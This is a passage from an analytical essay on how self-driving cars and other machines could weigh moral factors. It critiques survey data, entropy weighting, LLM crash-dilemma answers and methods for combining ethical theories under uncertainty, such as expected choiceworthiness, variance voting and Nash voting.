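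Mistral-Large and GPT-4o mini spared the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. These answers fit an absolute priority for pedestrians better than the tendency to minimize overall harm that Xu and colleagues describe. In 3,078 of the dilemmas, about 23%, sparing the pedestrians meant more expected deaths, calculated as group size multiplied by risk.

Only GPT-4 varied its answers enough for a useful logit model. Suppose six passengers each face a 60% risk of death and two pedestrians each face a 40% risk, with nobody young or female in either group. The expected deaths are 3.6 and 0.8, yet the fitted model predicts only a 6% chance that GPT-4 would save the passengers. The chance rises to 48% if the variable for the pedestrians' behavior is 1 instead of 0. In their account of GPT-4's decisions, Xu and colleagues take 1 to mean that the pedestrians are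 crossing legally. But that would make GPT-4 more willing to hit people who obey the law, so 1 more likely means jaywalking. A car that used such coefficients with the labels reversed would penalize pedestrians for crossing legally.

These models are outdated, and the results may not apply to newer ones. Even a current model's answers would be weaker evidence of public opinion than a survey, because they also depend on the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

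### Weights that measure variation

The entropy weight method produces weights from the spread of the data. Liu, Luo and Sheng (2024), in *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes*, applied it to crash dilemmas after collecting 15,090 answers from teachers, students and their families. The method first puts each factor's values on a scale from 0 to 1. If pᵢ is dilemma i's share of the factor's total over n dilemmas, the factor's entropy and weight are:

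E = −(1 / ln n) × Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

weight = (1 − E) / Σ (1 − E)

The first sum runs over the dilemmas and the second over the factors. A factor whose total is spread evenly over the dilemmas has the highest entropy, 1, and gets no weight. The more a factor's total is concentrated in a few dilemmas, the more weight it gets.

That makes sense for some purposes, such as hiring, where a factor that is the same for every candidate can't help an employer choose between them. But how much a factor varies has little to do with its moral importance. Suppose there are four dilemmas, in which harm has the values 1, 1, 1 and 0, and wearing a red coat has the values 1, 0, 0 and 0. Harm gets 17% of the weight and the red coat gets 83%. If the researchers added more dilemmas with red coats, the coat's weight would fall, although nobody's moral views had changed.

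Liu and colleagues tried to bring opinions into the method by multiplying each factor's value by the share of respondents who chose a given action. Their published entropies imply these weights:

| Factor | Standard method | With respondents' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Severity of harm | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Obeying traffic laws | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Number of people | 0.20 | 0.10 |
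| Age | 0.10 | 0.07 |

In a test on 40 dilemmas, the modified version agreed with public opinion more often than the standard one. Yet it halves the weight on the number of people and gives age the least weight, while the Moral Machine's users cared strongly about both. The modified weights still measure spread, but in a mixture of the researchers' scenarios and the respondents' answers. A logit model at least estimates the weights that best explain people's choices.

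### Approving of a car and buying it

Survey results also depend on the scenario people are given. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, with 451 people, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but most approved if it would save five or more.

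Someone who refuses to sacrifice the passenger for one pedestrian but agrees for five may give the passenger a weight between 1 and 5. They may also give the passenger a weight of exactly 1 and be slightly reluctant to intervene, since the car has to swerve to save the pedestrian. In a further survey, people also gave low marks to a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save one other, so the refusal may have nothing to do with passengers.

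People were less willing to buy the kind of car they approved of. Bonnefon and colleagues asked 259 people how likely they were to buy each kind, on a scale up to 100, and had some of them imagine riding with a family member. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to minimize deaths. Most people also opposed a law requiring the second kind. Among 393 people asked about such a law, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with the law and 59 without it.

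Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore increase road deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose self-driving cars that protect their passengers prevent 90% of road deaths when everyone uses them, cars that minimize deaths prevent 91%, and the benefit is proportional to their share of cars on the road. If half of all cars would be self-driving without the law, the law increases deaths when it reduces that share below about 49.5%. The exact threshold depends on the assumed percentages, but the law's extra benefit is probably small because crashes that force a choice between victims are rare.

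### Choosing a position in the lane

People seem less selfish when harm is unlikely. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and asked them to choose its position with a 99-step slider. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and the middle step made it least likely. The sample matched the population aged 18 to 69 by age, sex and federal state.

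Respondents moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more people in it, although this raised the total chance of a collision. When the self-driving car was empty, raising the number of people in one of the other cars from one to five shifted the self-driving car's position by about 9 steps on average. When respondents imagined sitting in the self-driving car, the shift was about 6 steps, but the difference between the two shifts was too small to distinguish from chance. They were apparently willing to accept a slightly higher risk to themselves to protect a larger group. In a follow-up with 108 people, nearly all understood that the middle was safest for the car's passenger.

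The slider position depends both on how people weigh the harms and on how quickly the risk rises as two cars get closer, so it isn't itself a weight. Suppose people want to minimize weighted deaths, and the risk of hitting a car doubles every D steps closer to it. Moving x steps from the middle then implies that hitting the fuller car counts as 2^(2x/D) times as bad as hitting the other. A move of 9 steps gives a ratio of about 2.4 if the risk doubles every 14 steps and about 5.9 if it doubles every 7. Counting each death equally would give a ratio of 5. Respondents saw bars representing the risk, but it is hard to know how precisely they used them.

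These results raise the question of whether people judge risks differently from certainties, as Nyholm and Smids suspected. Krügel's (2024) dissertation, also titled *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describes earlier experiments that tested this with 1,011 Americans. In a trolley case, 92% would divert the trolley from five people toward one. This share fell as the five became less likely to die, reaching 49% when their risk was 20%. At that risk, the expected number of deaths is one either way, so the expected-harm formula predicts a roughly even split. Answers followed a nearly identical pattern when a car put road workers at a risk of 1% or less. People's choices changed gradually with the risk, though they may not reason in terms of expected harm.

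In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Most people in every country traded off the probability of an accident against its severity, and national differences were small. The gap between what people approved of and what they wanted for themselves disappeared in all eight countries. The German study had found a slight preference for giving cyclists extra room, but participants in the new study did not favor cyclists beyond what their greater vulnerability would justify in any country.

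Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus is easier to reach on everyday risk than on crashes. That is plausible, but part of the agreement may come from the choice of questions. The German lane task varied the number of people and the type of vehicle, but left out age, sex and social status, on which the Moral Machine's clusters differed so much. The new finding about self-interest is easier to trust for small risks than for large ones. People who accept a tiny extra risk in a survey don't actually face it, and Krügel and Uhl themselves suggest repeating the German experiment with real money at stake.

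### From what people prefer to what a car should do

Even a perfect estimate of people's preferences wouldn't show that those preferences are right. The Moral Machine's users spared executives more often than homeless people, and dogs slightly more often than criminals, but hardly anyone would infer that an executive's death is worse than a homeless person's. Moving from "most people prefer this" to "a car should do this" requires the further premise that cars should do what most people prefer, which is a moral claim that no survey can establish.

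Krügel collects several versions of this objection from the philosophical literature. Nyholm points out that a survey records which option people prefer, while ethics requires weighing the arguments for each. Others object that gut reactions shouldn't decide questions of life and death, or that the preferences may be racist. People's views may also change once they have ridden in self-driving cars, which few survey respondents had done. Gros and colleagues found that many of their participants were uneasy about judging people by age but still let age influence their choices. A designer who wanted to respect their views would have to decide whether to follow their stated principle or their choices.

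Awad and colleagues accept some of this. They say public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis of policy, and they don't recommend that cars favor children just because users did. They defend surveys on the grounds that if people reject a car's ethics, they won't buy it or tolerate it on the roads, and the lives it could have saved will be lost. They also expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, so they think governments that ban distinctions by age, as Germany does, should be ready to explain why.

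This is a good reason to find out what people will tolerate. But the argument treats preferences only as facts that affect a policy's consequences, with no moral authority of their own. It also implies that the main question in most surveys is the wrong one. Acceptance depends on which cars people would buy or allow near them, and Bonnefon and colleagues found that this can differ sharply from what people consider moral. If enough customers refused to buy a car unless it favored their own ethnic group, the same argument would count in favor of building one. Anyone who uses the argument therefore also needs to explain which demands a manufacturer must refuse.

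Krügel and Uhl offer a different defense, based on legitimacy. Road users impose risks on one another, and under a contract theory a risk is justified only if those affected have agreed to it. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a driving program trained on the judgments of a representative sample could count as a kind of collective agreement. People give these judgments before they have a particular interest in the outcome, and the car then applies them to everyone. A human driver in a hurry, by contrast, easily forgets how much room they think a cyclist should get.

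Averaging people's answers doesn't mean that they all agree to the result. Someone who wanted the car to stay in the middle of the lane has not consented to the extra risk because other people moved the slider. Democracies also bind people who disagree, but they let opponents argue their case, protect them with rights and allow a later majority to change the law. A survey has none of these safeguards, and its respondents usually don't know that they might be setting policy. The German sample also left out children and people over 69, who have to share the roads with the cars too. Krügel and Uhl mention a popular vote as another way to collect the judgments. A vote would have a much better claim to legitimacy than an online panel, provided that it respected the same rights as other laws.

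Surveys have a more modest use in breaking ties. Moral arguments may rule out some weights and leave a range that reasonable people could accept. Within that range, public preference seems a fairer way to choose than a manufacturer's convenience. In the two-option example, the car swerves if the passenger's weight is below 1.2. If the arguments allow any weight from 0.8 to 1.1, the car swerves in every case and no survey is needed. If they allow any weight from 0.8 to 1.5, a survey could settle whether it swerves.

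The designer would still have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose nine people give the passenger a weight of 1 and one person gives a weight of 5. The mean is 1.4, so the car drives at the pedestrians, and one person with an extreme view has overruled the other nine. The car swerves if the designer instead uses the median, which is 1. It also swerves if the designer takes the mean after excluding the 5 for lying outside the acceptable range, or after replacing it with 1.5, the nearest acceptable weight, which gives a mean of 1.05.

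## Weighting whole ethical theories against each other

People who disagree about weights may also disagree about what kind of rule a machine should follow. Some would add up the harms, some would protect whoever is worst off, and some would forbid certain acts no matter what harm they would prevent. A designer who can't decide which theory is right can give each one a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and let all of them influence the decision. The credences might be the designer's own or reflect public support for each theory.

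Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied this idea to software agents that learn by trial and error. They start from a rule in the work of the philosopher William MacAskill, called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness is how good it is according to a given theory. The program multiplies each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory, then adds up the products:

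EC(a) = Σₜ cₜ × Wₜ(a)

Here cₜ is the credence in theory t, and Wₜ(a) is the score that theory gives to action a. The agent takes the action with the highest total. This is expected utility with credences in theories instead of probabilities of outcomes.

### The missing exchange rate

Suppose a trolley will kill five people unless a machine diverts it, which would kill one. In this example, utilitarianism counts deaths. A deontological (rule-based) theory forbids the machine to kill anyone and gives the forbidden act a score of −K.

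| Theory | Intervene | Don't intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | −K | 0 |

With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, intervening scores −0.5 − K/2 and not intervening scores −2.5. The machine intervenes if K is below 4 and stands by if K is above 4.

Neither theory determines K. The deontological theory only forbids one act and permits the other, and a score of −1 represents that as well as −1,000 does. Ecoffet and Lehman showed the effect of this choice by scoring the same deontological theory at −1 in one experiment and −10 in another. With five people on the track, the agent following the formula diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20% with the first score and above 71% with the second.

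The problem also affects theories that seem to use the same units. In the two-option example, adding up harms favors swerving by 0.10 (0.50 against 0.60), while maximin favors going straight by 0.20 (0.30 against 0.50). A designer unsure which theory is right should let the car swerve if their credence in adding up harms is above two-thirds. But someone who adds up harms could just as well use the average harm per person, which ranks the two actions in the same order. Dividing by three reduces the advantage of swerving to 0.033 and raises the required credence to 86%.

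Ecoffet and Lehman mention that researchers could ask experts what to do in various cases and infer a common scale from the answers. However, the answers would give them only K times the ratio of the credence in deontology to the credence in utilitarianism, not K itself. For example, a panel that is undecided about the trolley might give each theory a credence of 0.5 and set K at 4, or give deontology 0.1 and utilitarianism 0.9 and set K at 36.

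### When a credence of 1% decides

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains a collapsed person. The room on the left has four registered residents, with a 50% chance that they are inside. A utilitarian would send the robot left, where it would save two people on average. A deontologist who believes in an absolute duty to help someone in visible danger would send it right.

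| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although its designers are almost certain that it should go left. It would go right at any credence in deontology above about 1 in 9,000. Philosophers call this fanaticism, because a theory that hardly anyone accepts can determine the decision if the stakes are very high under that theory.

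Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. One drops the most extreme scores before averaging, and the other ranks actions by their median score, weighted by credence. They prove that the median is never fanatical. But with only two theories, the median is the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence. A designer with 51% credence in one theory would have to ignore the other theory even if the action were catastrophic under it.

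Whether the robot's choice is a mistake depends on where the 10,000 comes from. If the number is only a way of writing "forbidden", it shouldn't have this much influence. Szabo and colleagues, however, think the stakes really are higher under some theories, as with the absolute ban on torture, and that a designer can't simply normalize these differences away.

### Dividing by the spread

Variance voting does normalize them. For each theory, the program subtracts the average score of the available actions from each action's score, so that only relative action values remain. It then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores are spread around their average:

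vote = (score − average score) / standard deviation

In the trolley case, utilitarianism has an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, so its votes are +1 for intervening and −1 for standing by. Deontology has an average of −K/2 and a standard deviation of K/2, so its votes are −1 and +1. The machine multiplies these votes by its credences and intervenes if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5, whatever the value of K.

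This calculation also leaves out the number of deaths. With two options, it always gives votes of +1 and −1, so the theory with more credence would win whether five people or five million were on the track.

Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging the variance over all the situations the agent meets, instead of normalizing each decision separately. Suppose an agent meets two trolley cases equally often. Both have one person on the side track, but the first has two people on the main track and the second has ten. The utilitarian scores for the two options differ by 1 in the first case and by 9 in the second. After normalizing with the averaged variance, the utilitarian votes for diverting are 0.16 and 1.41, while the deontological vote against diverting is 1 in both cases. If the agent gives the two theories equal credence, it does nothing in the first case and diverts the trolley in the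 second. K still has no influence on the decision, but the number of people does.

The weight each theory gets depends on which situations are used to measure the spread of its values. If an agent often meets disasters involving thousands of people, the values utilitarianism assigns will be widely spread, so utilitarianism will have less influence in a case with ten people. Two identical machines with the same credences could therefore act differently in the same emergency because engineers trained them on different scenes.

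### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman tested their methods in small grid worlds. The trolley moves one square at a time, and the agent can divert it by standing on a switch before it reaches the fork. They trained each agent for 10 million steps, with one to ten people on the main track, and then recorded its choices over a wide range of credences. With variance voting, the agent diverted the trolley more readily when more people were in danger.

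The flaw appeared when they added a "doomsday" action that would harm a large number of people. Neither theory ever recommends it.

| Theory | Divert, harming one | Stand by, harming five | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The extra option widens the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, so dividing by the spread leaves utilitarianism with almost no influence on the choice between diverting the trolley and standing by. If the program normalizes over this decision alone, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley rises from 50% to 89%. Adding doomsday also often changed the trained agents' choice from diverting to standing by. Removing options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that even a small credence in a third theory that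 favors doomsday would bring the option back.

A planner for a real car considers many paths, including terrible ones, so the problem matters in practice. Adding a few paths through a crowd could change which sensible path the planner chooses.

### A budget of votes

Their other method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes to use over a whole episode, so no theory gains influence by scoring outcomes with larger numbers. At each step, a separate neural network for each theory casts votes for or against every action. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, takes the action with the highest total and reduces each theory's budget according to the votes it cast. Each network learns to get the best results for its own theory, given how the others vote.

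In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always determined the decision, however many people were on the track. Each network used its whole vote budget because there was no later decision to save votes for. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row on one budget, the number of people affected the first decision, because it could make sense to save votes for a more serious case later.

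Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another grid world, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it onto a track with two people, or do nothing.

| Theory | Push, harming one | Switch, harming two | Do nothing, harming ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is nearly as good as pushing by utilitarian standards and much less bad by deontological ones. But agents trained with Nash voting almost never chose it, because a slight lead in credence was enough for one theory to determine the action. Under variance voting, which normalizes the scores in the table, the compromise of switching gets the most votes for any credence in utilitarianism between about 23% and 88%.

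How a designer divides up the theories can also change the result. Suppose each theory gets a voting budget equal to its credence, and a budget of b gives a vote of √b. With 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two versions that have 20% credence each and reach the same verdict, their combined vote is 0.89 and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman prevent this by giving all theories equal budgets and multiplying the votes by the credences afterwards.

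The machine could avoid this arithmetic by picking one theory at random for each decision, with probabilities equal to its credences, and acting on that theory. But suppose it has a credence of 0.1% in a theory under which it should permanently shut down the internet. If it were able to do this, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand decisions.

Decisions that take several steps create a further problem. In one grid world, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. With a standard learning method, the utilitarian network voted strongly for lying because its estimates were calculated as if it would also control the next step. It was often outvoted at that next step, so the agent lied and saved nobody. Ecoffet and Lehman corrected this by training each network on what the agent would actually do next.

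These experiments are better at exposing flaws than at showing that a method is ready for use. Each result comes from one training run in a tiny world, and when Nash voting didn't settle, the researchers chose the plot they thought most representative. But the flaws in variance voting follow from its formula, so more training wouldn't remove them.

### Credences that change with the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the credence given to an ethical theory should depend on circumstances. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin that many diabetics may need. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin relies on a hurried forecast of how long the blockade will last. They would therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving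 the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

This can make the robot choose an action that every theory ranks lower. Suppose utilitarianism scores action A at 10 and action B at 9, while deontology scores them at 2 and 1. Both theories favor A. If the credence in utilitarianism is 0.5 for B but 0.09 for A, with the remainder in deontology, then A gets about 2.7 and B gets 5, so the robot chooses B. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They do not necessarily consider it a defect.

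This result is hard to accept as it stands because it depends on where a theory sets its zero point. Subtracting 20 from both utilitarian scores leaves the theory's advice unchanged, but A now gets about 0.9 and B gets −5, so the robot chooses A. If each theory had a single credence, adding a constant to its scores would never change the decision. A robot that distrusts a forecast could more easily account for this within utilitarianism, by giving the insulin's benefits a lower probability.

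### Arguing instead of adding

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, avoid a common scale altogether. They adapt a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who suggests judging a decision by imagining how it would look from each of its possible outcomes. For every outcome, their program generates an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An outcome of a different action defeats that argument if the answer to two questions is yes:

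- Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other one didn't?
- Did this action have a greater probability of violating that principle?

The utilitarian test is whether the other outcome was better and the other action had at least as high an expected utility, so a bad result doesn't count against a gamble that was reasonable at the time. The program adds up the probabilities of each action's undefeated outcomes and picks the action with the highest total.

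In the test case, a university library's records show that everyone else preparing for an exam has borrowed the same book. If the library's software recommended it to a student who starts revising the night before, the student's chance of passing would rise from 30% to 54%, but the other students would have a 5% chance of finding out how the software used their data. If passing has a value of 1, the program recommends the book when the harm of discovery is set at 1 and does not recommend it when the harm is set at 5. With only this theory, the procedure gives the same answers as expected utility, which favors recommending the book only when that harm is below 4.8.

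The difference appears when the program also applies a rule against misusing data. Recommending the book always breaks the rule, so all of its outcomes are open to criticism. Keeping quiet is open to criticism only if the student fails, so its remaining outcomes total 0.3. The program therefore keeps quiet, without anyone having to specify how many exam passes a data violation is worth.

Applied to the trolley, however, the procedure ignores the number of deaths. When every outcome is certain, each of the two actions is defeated by an objection under one of the theories, so the result is a tie whether five people are on the track or five thousand. If the people on the track have a 1% chance of escaping on their own, standing by has one possible outcome that is open to no objection under either theory. Diverting the trolley has none, so the machine stands by, whether five people are on the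 track or a million.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to sequences of actions. Stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning credences. In its example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbor Carla's house. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he takes Carla's, either of them might die, but expected deaths fall from 0.84 to 0.50. Someone who ranks a ban on theft above utilitarianism would presumably tell him to wait. A ranking needs no K, but under this one no number of lives could outweigh the theft.

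### Agents, deeds and consequences

The agent-deed-consequence model combines three theories differently, by treating each as an account of one part of ordinary moral judgment. *Deciphering moral intuition*, a 2018 study, identifies these parts as a person's character and intentions (most important in virtue ethics), the action itself (deontology), and its results (consequentialism). In this model, people judge each part as good or bad and combine the three judgments, so breaking a rule may be acceptable if the person meant well and things turned out well.

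Dubljević (2020), in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes using the ADC model in self-driving cars. He imagines five terrorists driving a truck into a crowd. A car that only counts lives might hit a pedestrian to avoid colliding with the truck and its five occupants. Dubljević's car would receive a signal marking the truck as hostile, and would then no longer let the five lives inside outweigh the pedestrian's. A false signal, however, could remove that protection from five innocent people.

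To use the model, a car needs a weight for each part. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, suggest scoring each part from 0 to 1 and giving it a relative weight. They asked 274 philosophers to rate short stories about everyday driving. In one story, a caring or abusive parent either stops at a yellow light or speeds up, then either gets the child to school or has a minor crash. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, gave slightly adapted stories to 457 professional ethicists, about half of whom watched the stories as videos. The table shows how many points each part added to the rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, when it was good instead of bad.

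| Study | Character | Following the rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pflanzer and colleagues, text | 2.07 | 2.73 | 1.08 |
| Cecchini and colleagues, text | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 |
| Cecchini and colleagues, video | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 |

Following the rules had the largest effect in the first study and a negative effect in the second, although both used text. The ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rules more favorably than those who obeyed them. A car using the first row's weights would put rules first, while one using the last row's would give almost no weight to whether it crashed.

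The numbers also depend on how strong the contrasts in the stories were. Child abuse is far worse than speeding up at a yellow light, so it isn't surprising that character often mattered more. If the crash had killed the child, the outcome would presumably have mattered much more. These effects therefore can't serve as general weights for character, rules and outcomes, for the same reason that K can't be derived from either theory in the trolley case.

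In both studies, people's preferred moral theory made no detectable difference to how much each part mattered to them. Both teams take this as a sign that people can agree on how cars should behave without agreeing on theory. That may be true of minor traffic incidents, the only kind either study tested. The finding also suggests that asking people which theory they support is a poor way to predict which decisions they will accept.

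### Fixed rules, learned preferences and a penalty of −100

In August 2026, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, described a program that takes over a self-driving car when braking can't prevent a collision. It chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. During training, it tries to maximize this reward:

R = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned + λ × R_explicit

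The first term contains fixed safety rules. The second comes from a model trained on people's judgments about which of two maneuvers was more ethical. The third contains the explicit demands of an ethical theory and is off by default (λ = 0). In the Kantian version, the third term deducts 100 points if the car swerves into a pedestrian, a penalty meant to be large enough that the car never does so.

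Mbrice and colleagues say that the weight of 0.7 makes human preferences the dominant signal, but this also depends on the size of the rewards being weighted. The program limits learned rewards to between −3 and 3, so those for two actions can differ by at most 6 points, or 4.2 after weighting. A difference of more than 14 points in the fixed safety reward would always outweigh them.

Mbrice and colleagues tested the program on 200 invented scenarios, keeping 40 for the final test. In the utilitarian version, the correct answer was whichever action injured the fewest pedestrians. The program got 42.5% of the test scenarios right after training with human preferences, whereas its accuracy peaked at 90.3% without them. They conclude that people reward self-sacrifice and inaction more than saving lives, and that the program faithfully learned this.

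The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The preferences came from only two people. Swerving left was correct in half of the scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%, yet the trained program never swerved left. A preference for heroism or inaction wouldn't explain why it swerved right but never left. A fault in the learned reward seems at least as likely, and Mbrice and colleagues report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences. The two percentages may not be comparable either, since no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%.

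The Kantian version learned to stay on course every time. Because that was the correct answer in all 200 scenarios, the result shows only that the training worked, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge.

### When a large penalty acts as a prohibition

A finite penalty works like an absolute rule only if nothing else in the sum can outweigh it. Learned preferences can offset at most 4.2 points, so the −100 penalty would easily outweigh them, and a penalty of 5 would have been enough. If the penalty had been part of the learned reward, the limit would have cut it to −3, and the weight of 0.7 would have reduced that to −2.1.

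A count of victims has no upper limit, so it can eventually outweigh the penalty. Suppose a designer combines the penalty with a deduction of 1 point for each person injured. Swerving into one pedestrian then loses 101 points, so the car does it to spare 102 people. If the deduction is 10 points per injury, the car does it to spare as few as 12. The −100 is therefore not a ban, though the designer may think of it as one, and the number of people needed to outweigh it depends on the points deducted per injury.

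The penalty has even less effect if the planner multiplies it by the probability of hitting someone, since a 1% risk subtracts only 1 point. Learned preferences alone could then justify a risk of up to 4.2%. The car could not drive at all without some discount of this kind, but the designer should choose the acceptable risk deliberately instead of leaving it to the ratio of two rewards.

A larger penalty raises the number of victims needed to outweigh it, but brings back fanaticism. If the designer has only a 1% credence in the prohibition, a penalty of 1,000,000 still lowers the act's expected choiceworthiness by 10,000. An infinite penalty would decide every case where it applied, however small the credence. Variance voting has the opposite effect, because in a choice between two actions it turns −100 and −1,000,000 into the same vote. A theory that absolutely forbids an act can then lose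 to a slightly more credible theory that mildly favors the act.

A designer who wants a real prohibition can leave out the number and remove forbidden actions before scoring the rest. The program then needs a separate rule for emergencies in which every action is forbidden, and a threshold below which a risk of violating the prohibition doesn't count.
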